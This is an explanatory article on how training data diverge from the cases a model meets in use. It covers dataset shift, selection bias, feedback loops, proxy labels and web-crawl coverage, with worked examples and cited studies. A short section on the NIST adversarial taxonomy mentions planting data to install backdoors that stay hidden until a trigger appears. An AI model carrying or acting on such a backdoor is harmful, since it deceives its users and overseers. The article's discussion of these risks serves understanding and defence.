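# How training data diverges from reality and what that does to trained models

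## What does it mean for training data to diverge from reality?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers collect the examples, known as training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to look for tumours in images, and chatbots use models trained the same way on text. Training data diverge from reality when the examples differ systematically from the cases the model will later handle, or from the truth about those cases. The training algorithm works only from the examples, so the difference carries over into the model.

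People commonly call this "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, object to the phrase because it treats a dataset as a finished object and hides the process that produced it. Faults enter at different steps of that process and need different fixes.

### What training minimises

An example usually has two parts. The input, x, is what the model receives, such as an X-ray, a loan application, or the opening words of a sentence. The label, y, is the recorded answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, whether the loan was repaid, or which word came next. A distribution specifies how often each combination of x and y occurs, and its rare cases form its tail. The training distribution, P_train(x, y), is the process that actually produced the training examples. The target population, P_use(x,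 y), is the cases the model will be used on, with their true answers. Suresh and Guttag instead call these cases the "use population" and keep "target population" for the group that the data collectors set out to sample.

Training also needs a loss function L, a measure of how wrong an output is, such as the squared difference between output and label. The algorithm then searches for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n examples:

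(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as a practical substitute for the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population. Nobody can compute the risk itself. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that doing so for a medical model would require data on every possible patient.

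The average loss over the training examples is a good substitute for the expected loss in use only if the examples come from the population of interest. As n grows, this average approaches the expected loss under P_train, even if P_train differs from P_use. Suppose 30% of past applicants with a certain profile defaulted in the training records, but the true figure among future applicants with that profile is 10%. Squared loss is minimised by predicting the average training label for the profile, so a flexible model with plenty of data will learn to predict 0.3.

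The mix of inputs also matters. A group that makes up 5% of the examples contributes 5% of the terms in the average loss, and a model of limited capacity can lower its total loss by doing worse on that group and slightly better on everyone else. Suresh and Guttag give the example of pregnant people, who might make up 5% of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40. Even if the sampling is perfect, the model will probably be less reliable for them because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

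Language models go through this procedure more than once. The first and largest round is pretraining, on a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of that text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. One common type of dataset is preference data, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick et al., 2026) defines as a collection of prompts, each with two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which scores responses numerically. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) lists the ways preference data fall short: annotators see only a small part of the possible prompts, they disagree with one another and with their own earlier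 judgments, and the prompts that come up in use differ from the annotated ones in topic, style and language.

An experiment by Driss and colleagues shows how much the composition of training data can matter. They trained a reward model on 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a platform where people compare chatbots' answers, and tested it on separate questions in mathematics, science and coding. They then used several thousand examples from those subjects to learn how much each Arena record should count during training, and retrained on the same records with these weights. The loss on unseen questions in those subjects fell by 15%. Some of that gain may come from giving less weight to careless or mistaken judgments, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the mix of topics.

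### Three meanings of "reality"

"Reality" can mean the world as it currently is. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between that world and the training sample, whether from unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement.

A model is used on only some of the cases that exist in the world. A lending model assesses people who apply for loans, and a hospital's image classifier classifies images of that hospital's patients. Data can describe one population accurately and still be wrong for another. Suresh and Guttag observe that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

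The behaviour that a model's makers want may match neither the training data nor reality. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of their framework, gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Better measurement cannot settle whether the search results should show the same 5%, and Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "societal bias" for cases where representative and accurate data record social arrangements that conflict with the decision-maker's goals. In their hypothetical example, a dataset that measures crime perfectly would have no statistical bias but would still reflect how a society defines crime and the conditions that produce it.

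Records of past decisions are the standard example of data that are accurate but a bad guide to future ones. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a program that a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote in the 1970s to do the first screening of applicants. The programmer studied how the selectors made their choices, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with their gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and members of racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record, and the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of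 some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

A person tuned this program by hand, whereas a modern system would use an algorithm, but the logic is the same. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone recorded the panel's gradings wrongly, but the gradings showed how the panel judged applicants, and the school wanted to know who deserved an interview. Amazon had a related problem decades later. According to Reuters' *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, the company trained a recruiting model on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 it realised that the system did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

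### Random and systematic error

Not every mistake of a trained model comes from divergence. A training set is a finite sample, and even a sample from exactly the right population differs from it by chance. The gap between a model's loss in use and its loss on the training examples therefore has two parts:

(loss in use − expected loss under P_train) + (expected loss under P_train − loss on the training examples)

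The right-hand bracket holds the random error, which for a given kind of model shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. This is enough if training and test data share one distribution, because the empirical risk then converges to the true risk (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). The left-hand bracket holds the systematic error and does not contain n. Hoiem's lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML* defines statistical bias in the same way, as an estimate that fails to converge to the true value even with infinite samples.

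Collecting more data from an unrepresentative source reduces chance error but doesn't correct the bias. Suppose that 2% of the cases a model handles in use are positive, but its developers draw their data from a source where half are. If they estimate the share of positives by counting, the typical chance error is about 5 percentage points with 100 examples, 0.5 with 10,000 and 0.05 with a million. All of these estimates centre on 50%, which is 48 points too high.

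A model can make errors even when its training data does not diverge from reality. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, the analysis by Kalai and colleagues predicts that the pretrained model will give false answers for at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. These errors arise because the text mentions some facts too rarely, and more text about the same people would reduce them.

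Practitioners who cannot tell the two kinds of error apart may choose the wrong fix. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to rate job candidates and finds that it seldom rates women as suitable. He adds many more women to the data but sees no change, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones. The first colleague changed the training distribution by collecting the particular cases her data lacked. More records from the original source would have helped her less.

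### A worked example

For example, a classifier might raise an alarm for each case it labels positive, and label 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases correctly. Its developers built and tested it on data in which half the cases were positive, but in use only 2% are. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases from the developers' data and 1,000 cases from use.

| | Half of cases positive | 2% of cases positive |
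|---|---|---|
| True positives in the population | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| True negatives in the population | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 450 / 500 = 90% | 18 / 116 ≈ 16% |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 90% | 90% |

In use, correct alarms make up 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 of all cases and false alarms make up 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. The share of alarms that are correct, called the precision or positive predictive value, is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. The classifier is the same in both columns and still raises a false alarm on one negative in ten, but in use there are 49 negatives for every positive.

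The example also shows why the best model under P_train need not be the best under P_use. The classifier errs on 10% of cases in either population, while a rule that never raises an alarm errs on 50% of the balanced data but only 2% of the cases in use. If every mistake counts equally, minimising average loss therefore selects the classifier on the balanced data and the silent rule on the target population. Few hospitals would want the silent rule, since a missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to give missed tumours more weight in the loss function, but the average loss would still have to be calculated with the frequencies in the target population.

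The calculation assumes that the two 90% rates carry over unchanged, the special case statisticians call label shift. According to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, the rates for medical tests likewise hold steady only if the settings and the patients are similar.

Measured precision comes close to what the formula predicts. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the items were actual positives. The detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% precision on the third pool, while the formula, using that pool's share of positives, gives 17.7%. The perfect score on the first pool was not evidence that the detector was accurate, because a pool without negatives cannot produce a false alarm.

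*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous change in images of the oesophagus. About 5% of the training images were positive, but the organisers scored the entries at one positive to a hundred negatives, which is closer to what doctors see in routine surveillance. Several of the eleven teams separated positive from negative images well overall, but the positive predictive value stayed low for most of them.

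### Why a held-out test set gives no warning

Developers check their models before use, usually on a held-out test set, a portion of the examples kept out of training. With 1,000 loan records, for instance, they might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model, and keep 300 for the final measurement. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the test examples often come from a random split of the original data. Their average loss then estimates the expected loss under P_train, the same quantity that training minimised.

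In the worked example, 300 held-out cases from the balanced source would contain about 150 positives, and the classifier would raise about 135 correct alarms and 15 false ones, for a measured precision of 90%. A test set a thousand times larger would also give 90%, with a smaller margin of error. *When not to use machine learning* (2022) separates two things people expect of a test set, that it contains cases the model has not seen and that it represents the conditions of use. A random split meets only the first expectation. The error may also go unnoticed once the model is in use, because the true answer is typically unknown when the model makes its prediction.

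Models often score lower on data from elsewhere than they did in internal tests. *External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical-imaging algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A change in the frequency of positives does not by itself change AUROC, so those losses are in addition to the effect in the worked example. A drop is not inevitable. The model that Hahlbohm and colleagues tested, which detects blood clots in the lungs, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on 1,038 patients in Dresden.

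A test set split off at random has the same kinds of label faults and the same mix of cases as the training data. If St George's had set aside some of the panel's gradings to check its program, the program would probably have agreed with them closely, because they came from the same panel as the gradings used to build it.

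## How are the mechanisms classified?

Researchers classify the faults of training data in at least five ways: by which part of the distribution changes, at what stage of development the fault enters, why records are missing, how a model's decisions get back into its data, and what an attacker aims to do. The same fault can therefore have a different name in each scheme.

Crime records from police patrols are a useful test case. Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, and a crime occurs in each on 10 days out of 100. Patrols visit A on 80 of the 100 days and B on 20. They record every crime on the days they visit and nothing on the other days, so the records will typically show eight crimes in A and two in B. The police then train a model on the records and send more patrols where it predicts more crime. An investigation of PredPol, a real crime prediction system, found that it disproportionately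 targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, as Baumann reports in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

### The part of the distribution that changes

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book from 2009, use the term "dataset shift" for any difference between training and use in the distribution P(x, y). There are two ways to write this distribution as a product:

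P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x)

P(x, y) = P(x | y) × P(y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. P(y) is the frequency of each answer, and P(x | y) describes what the inputs look like among cases that share an answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use these factors to define three kinds of shift:

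- Covariate shift: P(x) differs between training and use, while P(y | x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.
- Label shift: P(y) differs, while P(x | y) stays the same. They call this "prior probability shift".
- Concept shift: P(y | x) differs while P(x) stays the same, or P(x | y) differs while P(y) stays the same.

In the scheme Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed in 2012, the right way to factor the distribution depends on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. A cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is credit-card fraud, so the input causes the answer, and a change in the mix of behaviour is covariate shift. A disease causes its symptoms, so the answer causes the input, and an epidemic produces label shift because more people are ill but the symptoms of the disease stay the same. Both factors can also change at once,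 which they thought was rarer than the other cases and impossible to solve at the time.

The distinction affects whether a good model stays good. Amos Storkey, who wrote the book's opening chapter, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a model that had learned the true risks would need no correction. This assumes the model is flexible enough to express the true relationship. A later chapter shows that standard estimates are heavily biased under covariate shift if the model is too simple.

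Label shift can make even a perfectly trained model wrong. In the earlier worked example, the share of positives fell from 50% to 2%, and the chance that an alarm was correct fell from 90% to 16%. That chance is P(y | x) for an input that sets off the alarm, so the change in P(y) also changed P(y | x). Label shift differs from concept shift because positive and negative cases each still look the way they did in training.

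Developers often cannot know in advance which kind of shift they face. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that estimates based on covariate shift and on label shift tend to differ conspicuously. Suppose the developers in the worked example see only that the classifier now raises an alarm on 11.6% of cases instead of 50%. If they assume covariate shift, 90% of cases with an alarm and 10% of cases without one are still positive, so the share of positives is 0.9 × 0.116 + 0.1 × 0.884, or about 19%. If they assume label shift, the share p satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.116, which gives 2%. The alarm rate fits both assumptions, so developers need other knowledge to choose between them. The paper recommends a label-shift model where the answer causes the inputs.

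A single change can also satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. This can happen when every input has only one possible answer, so that P(y | x) is always 0 or 1, and the frequency of the answers changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by counting a change as covariate shift only if P(x | y) changes too.

The same change can be classified differently depending on which inputs the developers record. Suppose the risk of lung cancer depends on smoking and age, and the people the model is used on are older than those in the training data. This is covariate shift for a model that receives both smoking habits and age, but not for one that receives only smoking habits, because the risk at each level of smoking has changed. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), label shift is more robust because it remains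 label shift when developers reduce the information in the inputs.

Authors do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), the reverse of the usual meaning, and another that gave two non-equivalent definitions. In their closing summary, they give a condition for label shift that contradicts their formal definition.

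The kind of shift in the patrol records depends on what the police treat as one example. If each patrol visit is an example, district A supplies 80 examples with 8 crimes and B supplies 20 with 2. This is covariate shift, because the crime rate is correct at 10% in both districts, but A makes up 80% of the examples instead of half. If the police instead treat each day in each district as an example, and count every day without a recorded crime as a day without crime, the mix of districts is correct but the crime rate appears to be 8% in A and 2% in B. This is concept shift, because the recorded crime rate in each district differs from the true rate.

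### The stage where the fault enters

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm, which they arrange by stage of development. Three of them arise in the data:

- Historical bias occurs when the data are accurate but the world they describe leads to a harmful model.
- Representation bias occurs when the sample contains too little of some part of the population. Data on an infectious disease, for example, may cover only people who seemed ill enough for further screening.
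- Measurement bias occurs in the choice or recording of features and labels, often because a proxy stands in for something that nobody can observe directly. If a company counts errors to judge its workers and monitors one factory more strictly, it will find more errors there.

The other four arise when people build, test or use the model. Aggregation bias comes from applying one model to groups that need different ones. A general language tool may misclassify a young Chicago resident's post as aggressive when the post quotes a local rapper's lyrics. Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen differences in performance, such as compressing a model in a way that reduces accuracy on rare cases. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative benchmarks, the standard datasets that developers use to compare models. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face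 benchmarks, so testing on them did not reveal how badly commercial systems performed for this group. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, for example when courts use a prediction of future crime to help set the length of a sentence.

Classifying the mechanisms by stage helps in choosing a remedy. Suresh and Guttag represent data collection as a series of functions. The function s selects the sample, and r and t turn people's real attributes and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data with a better sampling method changes s, which can repair representation bias, but it leaves r and t unchanged, so fixing measurement bias requires better ways of measuring those attributes and outcomes.

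Suresh and Guttag treat arrest records as a case of measurement bias. Police watch minority communities more closely, so the relationship between crimes and arrests is different there. If a district had no patrols and was absent from the data, the fault would be representation bias under the same framework. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their categories can overlap.

### The reason why records are missing

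Statisticians have an older scheme for incomplete data, which goes back to Donald Rubin. It sorts by what determines whether a value is missing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply it to training sets with a variable s, which is 1 if a case enters the training set and 0 if it does not. This s is unrelated to Suresh and Guttag's function. The training distribution is then proportional to P(s = 1 | x, y) × P_use(x, y), and the three classes differ in what s depends on:

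- Missing completely at random: s depends on neither x nor y. The dataset is smaller, but there is no shift.
- Missing at random: s depends on x, but among cases with the same x it does not depend on y. This can produce covariate shift.
- Missing not at random: s may depend on y even among cases with the same x. This can produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or several of them together.

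The name "missing at random" is misleading. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and it doesn't choose borrowers at random. But if its choice depends only on the application form, and it keeps the forms of everyone it rejects, the repayment records are missing at random in the technical sense. The bank can then estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to enter the data. If loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions that help to predict repayment, the records would be missing not at random, and the forms would no longer be enough to correct for how borrowers were chosen.

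Even in the easier case, if the bank rejects every applicant of a certain kind, it has no repayment records for them, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call censorship. They also add a fourth class, in which selection depends only on y. This can produce label shift, as when developers collect equal numbers of positive and negative cases for a condition that is rare where the model is used.

Selection can only leave out cases that exist in the target population, so it cannot explain why training data contain kinds of input that never occur in use. That difference must have another cause, such as a change in the world since collection.

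How the patrol data is classified depends on how the police decide where to go. If a lottery gave every district the same chance of a visit each day, the unrecorded days would be missing completely at random. If a timetable sends more patrols to district A, the unrecorded days are missing at random, provided the district is among the inputs. If officers instead follow tip-offs that do not enter the data, they visit on days when a crime is more likely, and the other days are missing not at random. The police need a log of their visits to use the scheme, because without one, a day that nobody observed looks the same in the records as a day without crime.

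### The path of feedback

Rubin's classes describe a dataset at one point in time. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, study systems whose decisions affect later data. They reviewed 24 papers and distinguish five loops according to what the decision changes:

- A sampling loop changes who comes forward. Non-native speakers may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which leaves its developers with recordings of native speakers only.
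- An individual loop changes people themselves, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions.
- A feature loop changes what the system observes about a person. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, and a default lowers it.
- An outcome loop changes the result before anyone records it. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.
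- An ML model loop, where ML stands for machine learning, determines which examples enter the next training set. A hiring system, for example, gains information only about the skills of candidates the employer hired.

*Closing the Loop* (2023), a short version of the same work, connects the loops with types of bias similar to Suresh and Guttag's. Sampling and ML model loops can cause representation bias, while feature and outcome loops can cause measurement bias. The individual loop has a separate name, "life bias", because it changes the people and not just the records about them. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

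*Closing the Loop* gives predictive policing as an example of an ML model loop, since the algorithm registers crime only in neighbourhoods that have patrols. It links that loop to representation bias, whereas Suresh and Guttag classify arrest records as measurement bias. This apparent disagreement depends on what counts as an example. A rarely patrolled district has too few examples if each police visit counts as one, but if each day counts as one, it has enough examples and many of them have the wrong label.

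The scheme also distinguishes cases that look identical in the data. If commanders drew up the timetable without consulting the model, the records would show the same eight crimes and two crimes, but there would be no loop. When the model directs the patrols, its predictions help produce the records that seem to confirm them. If the patrols also deter crime, they change the outcome itself, and once the police retrain the model on the results, there is also an outcome loop.

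### The aim of an attacker

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. It sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants. Attacks on availability make a model perform badly in general, attacks on integrity make it produce particular wrong outputs, and attacks on privacy extract confidential information. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds attacks that let people misuse the model in ways its developers tried to prevent.

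Planting data can serve several of these aims. An attacker who fills a dataset with random labels may want to make the model useless, while one who installs a backdoor usually wants the model to work normally until the trigger appears. The other schemes use the word "adversarial" for different things. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use it for an adversary who changes the inputs a deployed model receives but not its training data, like a spammer who rewrites messages to get past a filter. Pagan and colleagues call a feedback loop adversarial if it works through strategic behaviour by the people the decisions affect, such as applicants who learn what raises their score.

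The NIST taxonomy covers the patrol records only if someone tries to corrupt them. If patrols visited both districts equally but someone filed false reports from A to keep the police there, that would be an attack on integrity, even if the records again showed four times as many crimes in A as in B. Applying the taxonomy therefore requires knowing people's intentions, which the records may not contain.

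### The mechanisms compared

The table below combines these sources, none of which contains it in this form. The column on what changes is based on the factors of Moreno-Torres and colleagues and on Suresh and Guttag's distinction between sampling and measurement. In the column on causes, the model's own role comes from Pagan and colleagues, and the adversary comes from the NIST taxonomy. "Nobody" means that no one intends the fault, although people's choices often produce it.

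The last column builds on Pagan and colleagues' idea of a loop. A mechanism renews itself if using one model adds new faults to the data for the next. Pagan and colleagues studied decisions about people, so the row on model-written text extends their idea to a different setting. Researchers discuss that case as "model collapse", a term they define in several ways.

| Mechanism | What changes | Who or what causes it | Does it renew itself with each round of training? |
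|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed collection | Which cases enter the data: P(x), P(y) or both, and sometimes P(y \| x) | Nobody | No. The same collection method repeats the skew, but training does not add to it. |
| Ageing | The world, while the data stay fixed; any factor of P(x, y) can change | Nobody | No. The gap can grow with time, whether or not anyone trains a model. |
| Wrong or proxy labels | The recorded answer for a given input, P(y \| x) | Nobody | No. The error persists as long as the method of labelling does. |
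| Feedback from decisions | Who enters the data, what the records show about them, or the people themselves | The model itself | Yes, if developers retrain on data that its decisions affected. |
| Text written by other models | The mix and accuracy of the training text | The model itself, or an earlier one | Yes, if each new model trains on the output of earlier ones. |
| Deliberate planting | Examples or labels that the attacker chooses | An adversary | Not by itself. The planted examples keep their effect only while they remain in the data or the attacker adds more. |

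## What happens when the collected cases differ from those the model will meet?

Selection bias occurs when a case's chance of entering the data depends on properties that matter to the prediction. Some groups may be missing altogether, but even slight differences in that chance can spoil an estimate, including in a very large dataset. An exact formula describes this effect for the simplest task, estimating a population's average from a sample's average.

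### How a small correlation spoils a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the formula in a few steps. Take a population of N people, n of whom are in the data. Let G be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for the rest. The sample mean equals the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by n/N. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √((n/N) × (1 − n/N)). The result simplifies to:

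sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of G, and ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population. Meng calls ρ the "data defect correlation", which is positive if people with high values of G are more likely to be in the data. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, however people collected it, provided the recorded values are true.

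Suppose N is 250 million, n is 250,000 and ρ is 0.005. The square root is then √999, or 31.6, and the error is 0.005 × 31.6 = 0.158 standard deviations. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals 0.158σ when m is about 40. The 250,000 records therefore estimate the average about as well as a random sample of 40 people.

Even a correlation as small as 0.005 can mean a large difference in response rates. If half the population would answer yes to a question, σ is 0.5 and the sample shows 57.9% instead of 50%, because about 116 of every 100,000 people who would say yes respond, compared with 84 of every 100,000 who would say no. A researcher who mistook the responses for a random sample would report 57.9% with a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points.

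Random sampling avoids the problem because nothing about a person affects their chance of selection. It keeps the correlation ρ to around 1/√N, or 0.00006 in this example. Other collection methods don't guarantee this. Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate ρ for Donald Trump's support and found about −0.005, which means Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

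More data from the same source would not help. If both response rates in the example doubled, the sample would grow to 500,000 people but still show 57.9%, and ρ would rise to 0.007. Researchers also cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because R is 1 for everyone in it. They need the true average from another source.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided such a benchmark when it published counts of the COVID-19 vaccine doses given in the US. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

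| Survey | Whom it recruited | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 75,000 per wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A panel recruited by post | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 percentage points |

Both large surveys overestimated vaccine uptake, and their errors grew between January and May. The small survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April, a week of Facebook responses estimated national uptake no better than a random sample of 10 people would. The CDC's counts may also contain errors, but even allowing for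 5% imprecision in them, the Facebook survey was off by 14 to 20 percentage points.

In *Big data, big problems*, a response to an earlier version of the analysis, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two members of the group that ran the Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated uptake but defend its usefulness. They argue that Meng's identity measures only how well a dataset estimates a population average, whereas they designed the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places. An error that is the same everywhere does not affect a ranking of states. By early May, the rank correlation between the survey's state estimates and the CDC's had reached 0.8. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did by the summer.

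Reinhart and Tibshirani's evidence on rankings is persuasive, and Bradley and colleagues also report that the survey's state rankings had improved by May. The evidence on trends is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that the survey's estimates for each state mostly rose in step with official figures, but they measure this with a rank correlation. The share of people with a first dose could hardly fall, so any survey whose estimates rose steadily would have a high correlation. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccine uptake rose.

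A trained model's errors can matter for one use and not for another. If a lending model overstates every applicant's risk by the same amount, a bank can still use it to choose the safest applicants, but interest rates based on its estimates will be wrong. Meng similarly says that data quality depends on the purpose of the analysis.

Surveys in Germany and India also missed the true vaccination rate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official records and found errors from −10.7 to +17.8 percentage points, with a median absolute error of 9.8. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey with 2,700. But small samples are not always accurate.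 Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized US surveys, and two also missed the CDC figure.

### From averages to trained models

Meng's identity also applies to test sets, with G as the model's loss on each case, because the average test loss is a sample mean. If cases with higher loss are less likely to be in the test set, ρ is negative and the measured loss is too low. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of the limits of passively collected data, also concludes that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to correct for poor sampling.

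*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a well-known example from face analysis, tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The error rate never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. According to MIT News, the rate for darker-skinned women was above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two.

On the face benchmark with only 4.4% darker-skinned women, a system that misclassified 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of 2.3%. Buolamwini and Gebru found unequal performance, but because they tested finished products, their results alone cannot establish that the training data caused it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) attributes the failure to both unbalanced training data and the way companies evaluated their systems.

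*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes a 2019 follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies named in the original study had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. The 2018 figures therefore don't show how accurate current systems are.

Public face datasets still contain few people with dark skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in several popular datasets into the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale. None of the datasets, including those built to test fairness, had a significant share of faces in the five darkest shades. The study compares them with an ideal of 10% per shade, a design choice that helps to measure accuracy for every shade but does not describe any real population. A dataset that matched the users of a particular product would probably have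 a different mix.

### Which text reaches a language model

The text used to train a language model is a non-random sample of the world's writing. Much of it comes from the web, where a page is included only if a crawler (a program that follows links and downloads pages) finds it, the publisher permits the download, and the page passes the developers' filters. Each step can only remove text that passed the previous ones.

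#### What crawlers reach

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the largest source of text for many training datasets. Roughly every month, it publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion addresses. Its crawler cannot fetch everything, so it limits how many pages it takes from each site and prioritizes well-connected sites. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) study the effects of this policy in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. All three work for the foundation that runs the archive.

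One model treats the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample, while some sites disappear and new ones replace them between crawls. With a single rate of sampling and survival, the model did not fit the data from 2020 to 2025. It fit much better with the urn divided into a stable core, which every crawl captures, and a changing remainder, which each crawl captures only in part. The core made up about 40% of domains, but it makes up a larger share of any single crawl because each crawl misses some of the remainder.

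The urn contains only sites the crawler's policy makes eligible, so these estimates do not measure Common Crawl's coverage of the entire web. Paris and colleagues also fitted their model to the German Academic Web, a half-yearly archive of university sites. Outside the archive's small core, each crawl captured about 51% of the pages then online, and 62% of pages survived until the next crawl. At those rates, about 27% of pages disappear before any crawl captures them, not counting pages that appear and vanish between two crawls. Paris and colleagues note that later filtering cannot recover pages the crawler never fetched.

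Common Crawl broadly resembles the web that people visit. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared a sample of one billion tokens (the short units into which developers split text) from Common Crawl with the million most visited websites. The sample had a similar mix of topics and languages, but less adult content and more German. The comparison cannot detect differences within a category, such as a different balance of careful and careless newspapers.

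#### Which publishers refuse

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file named robots.txt. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect such requests, and many publishers then began to block it. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites. They also checked 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and factual accuracy.

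| Group of websites | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top thousand websites | 25.2% |
| Top million websites | 10.6% |
| Shopping websites | 4.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
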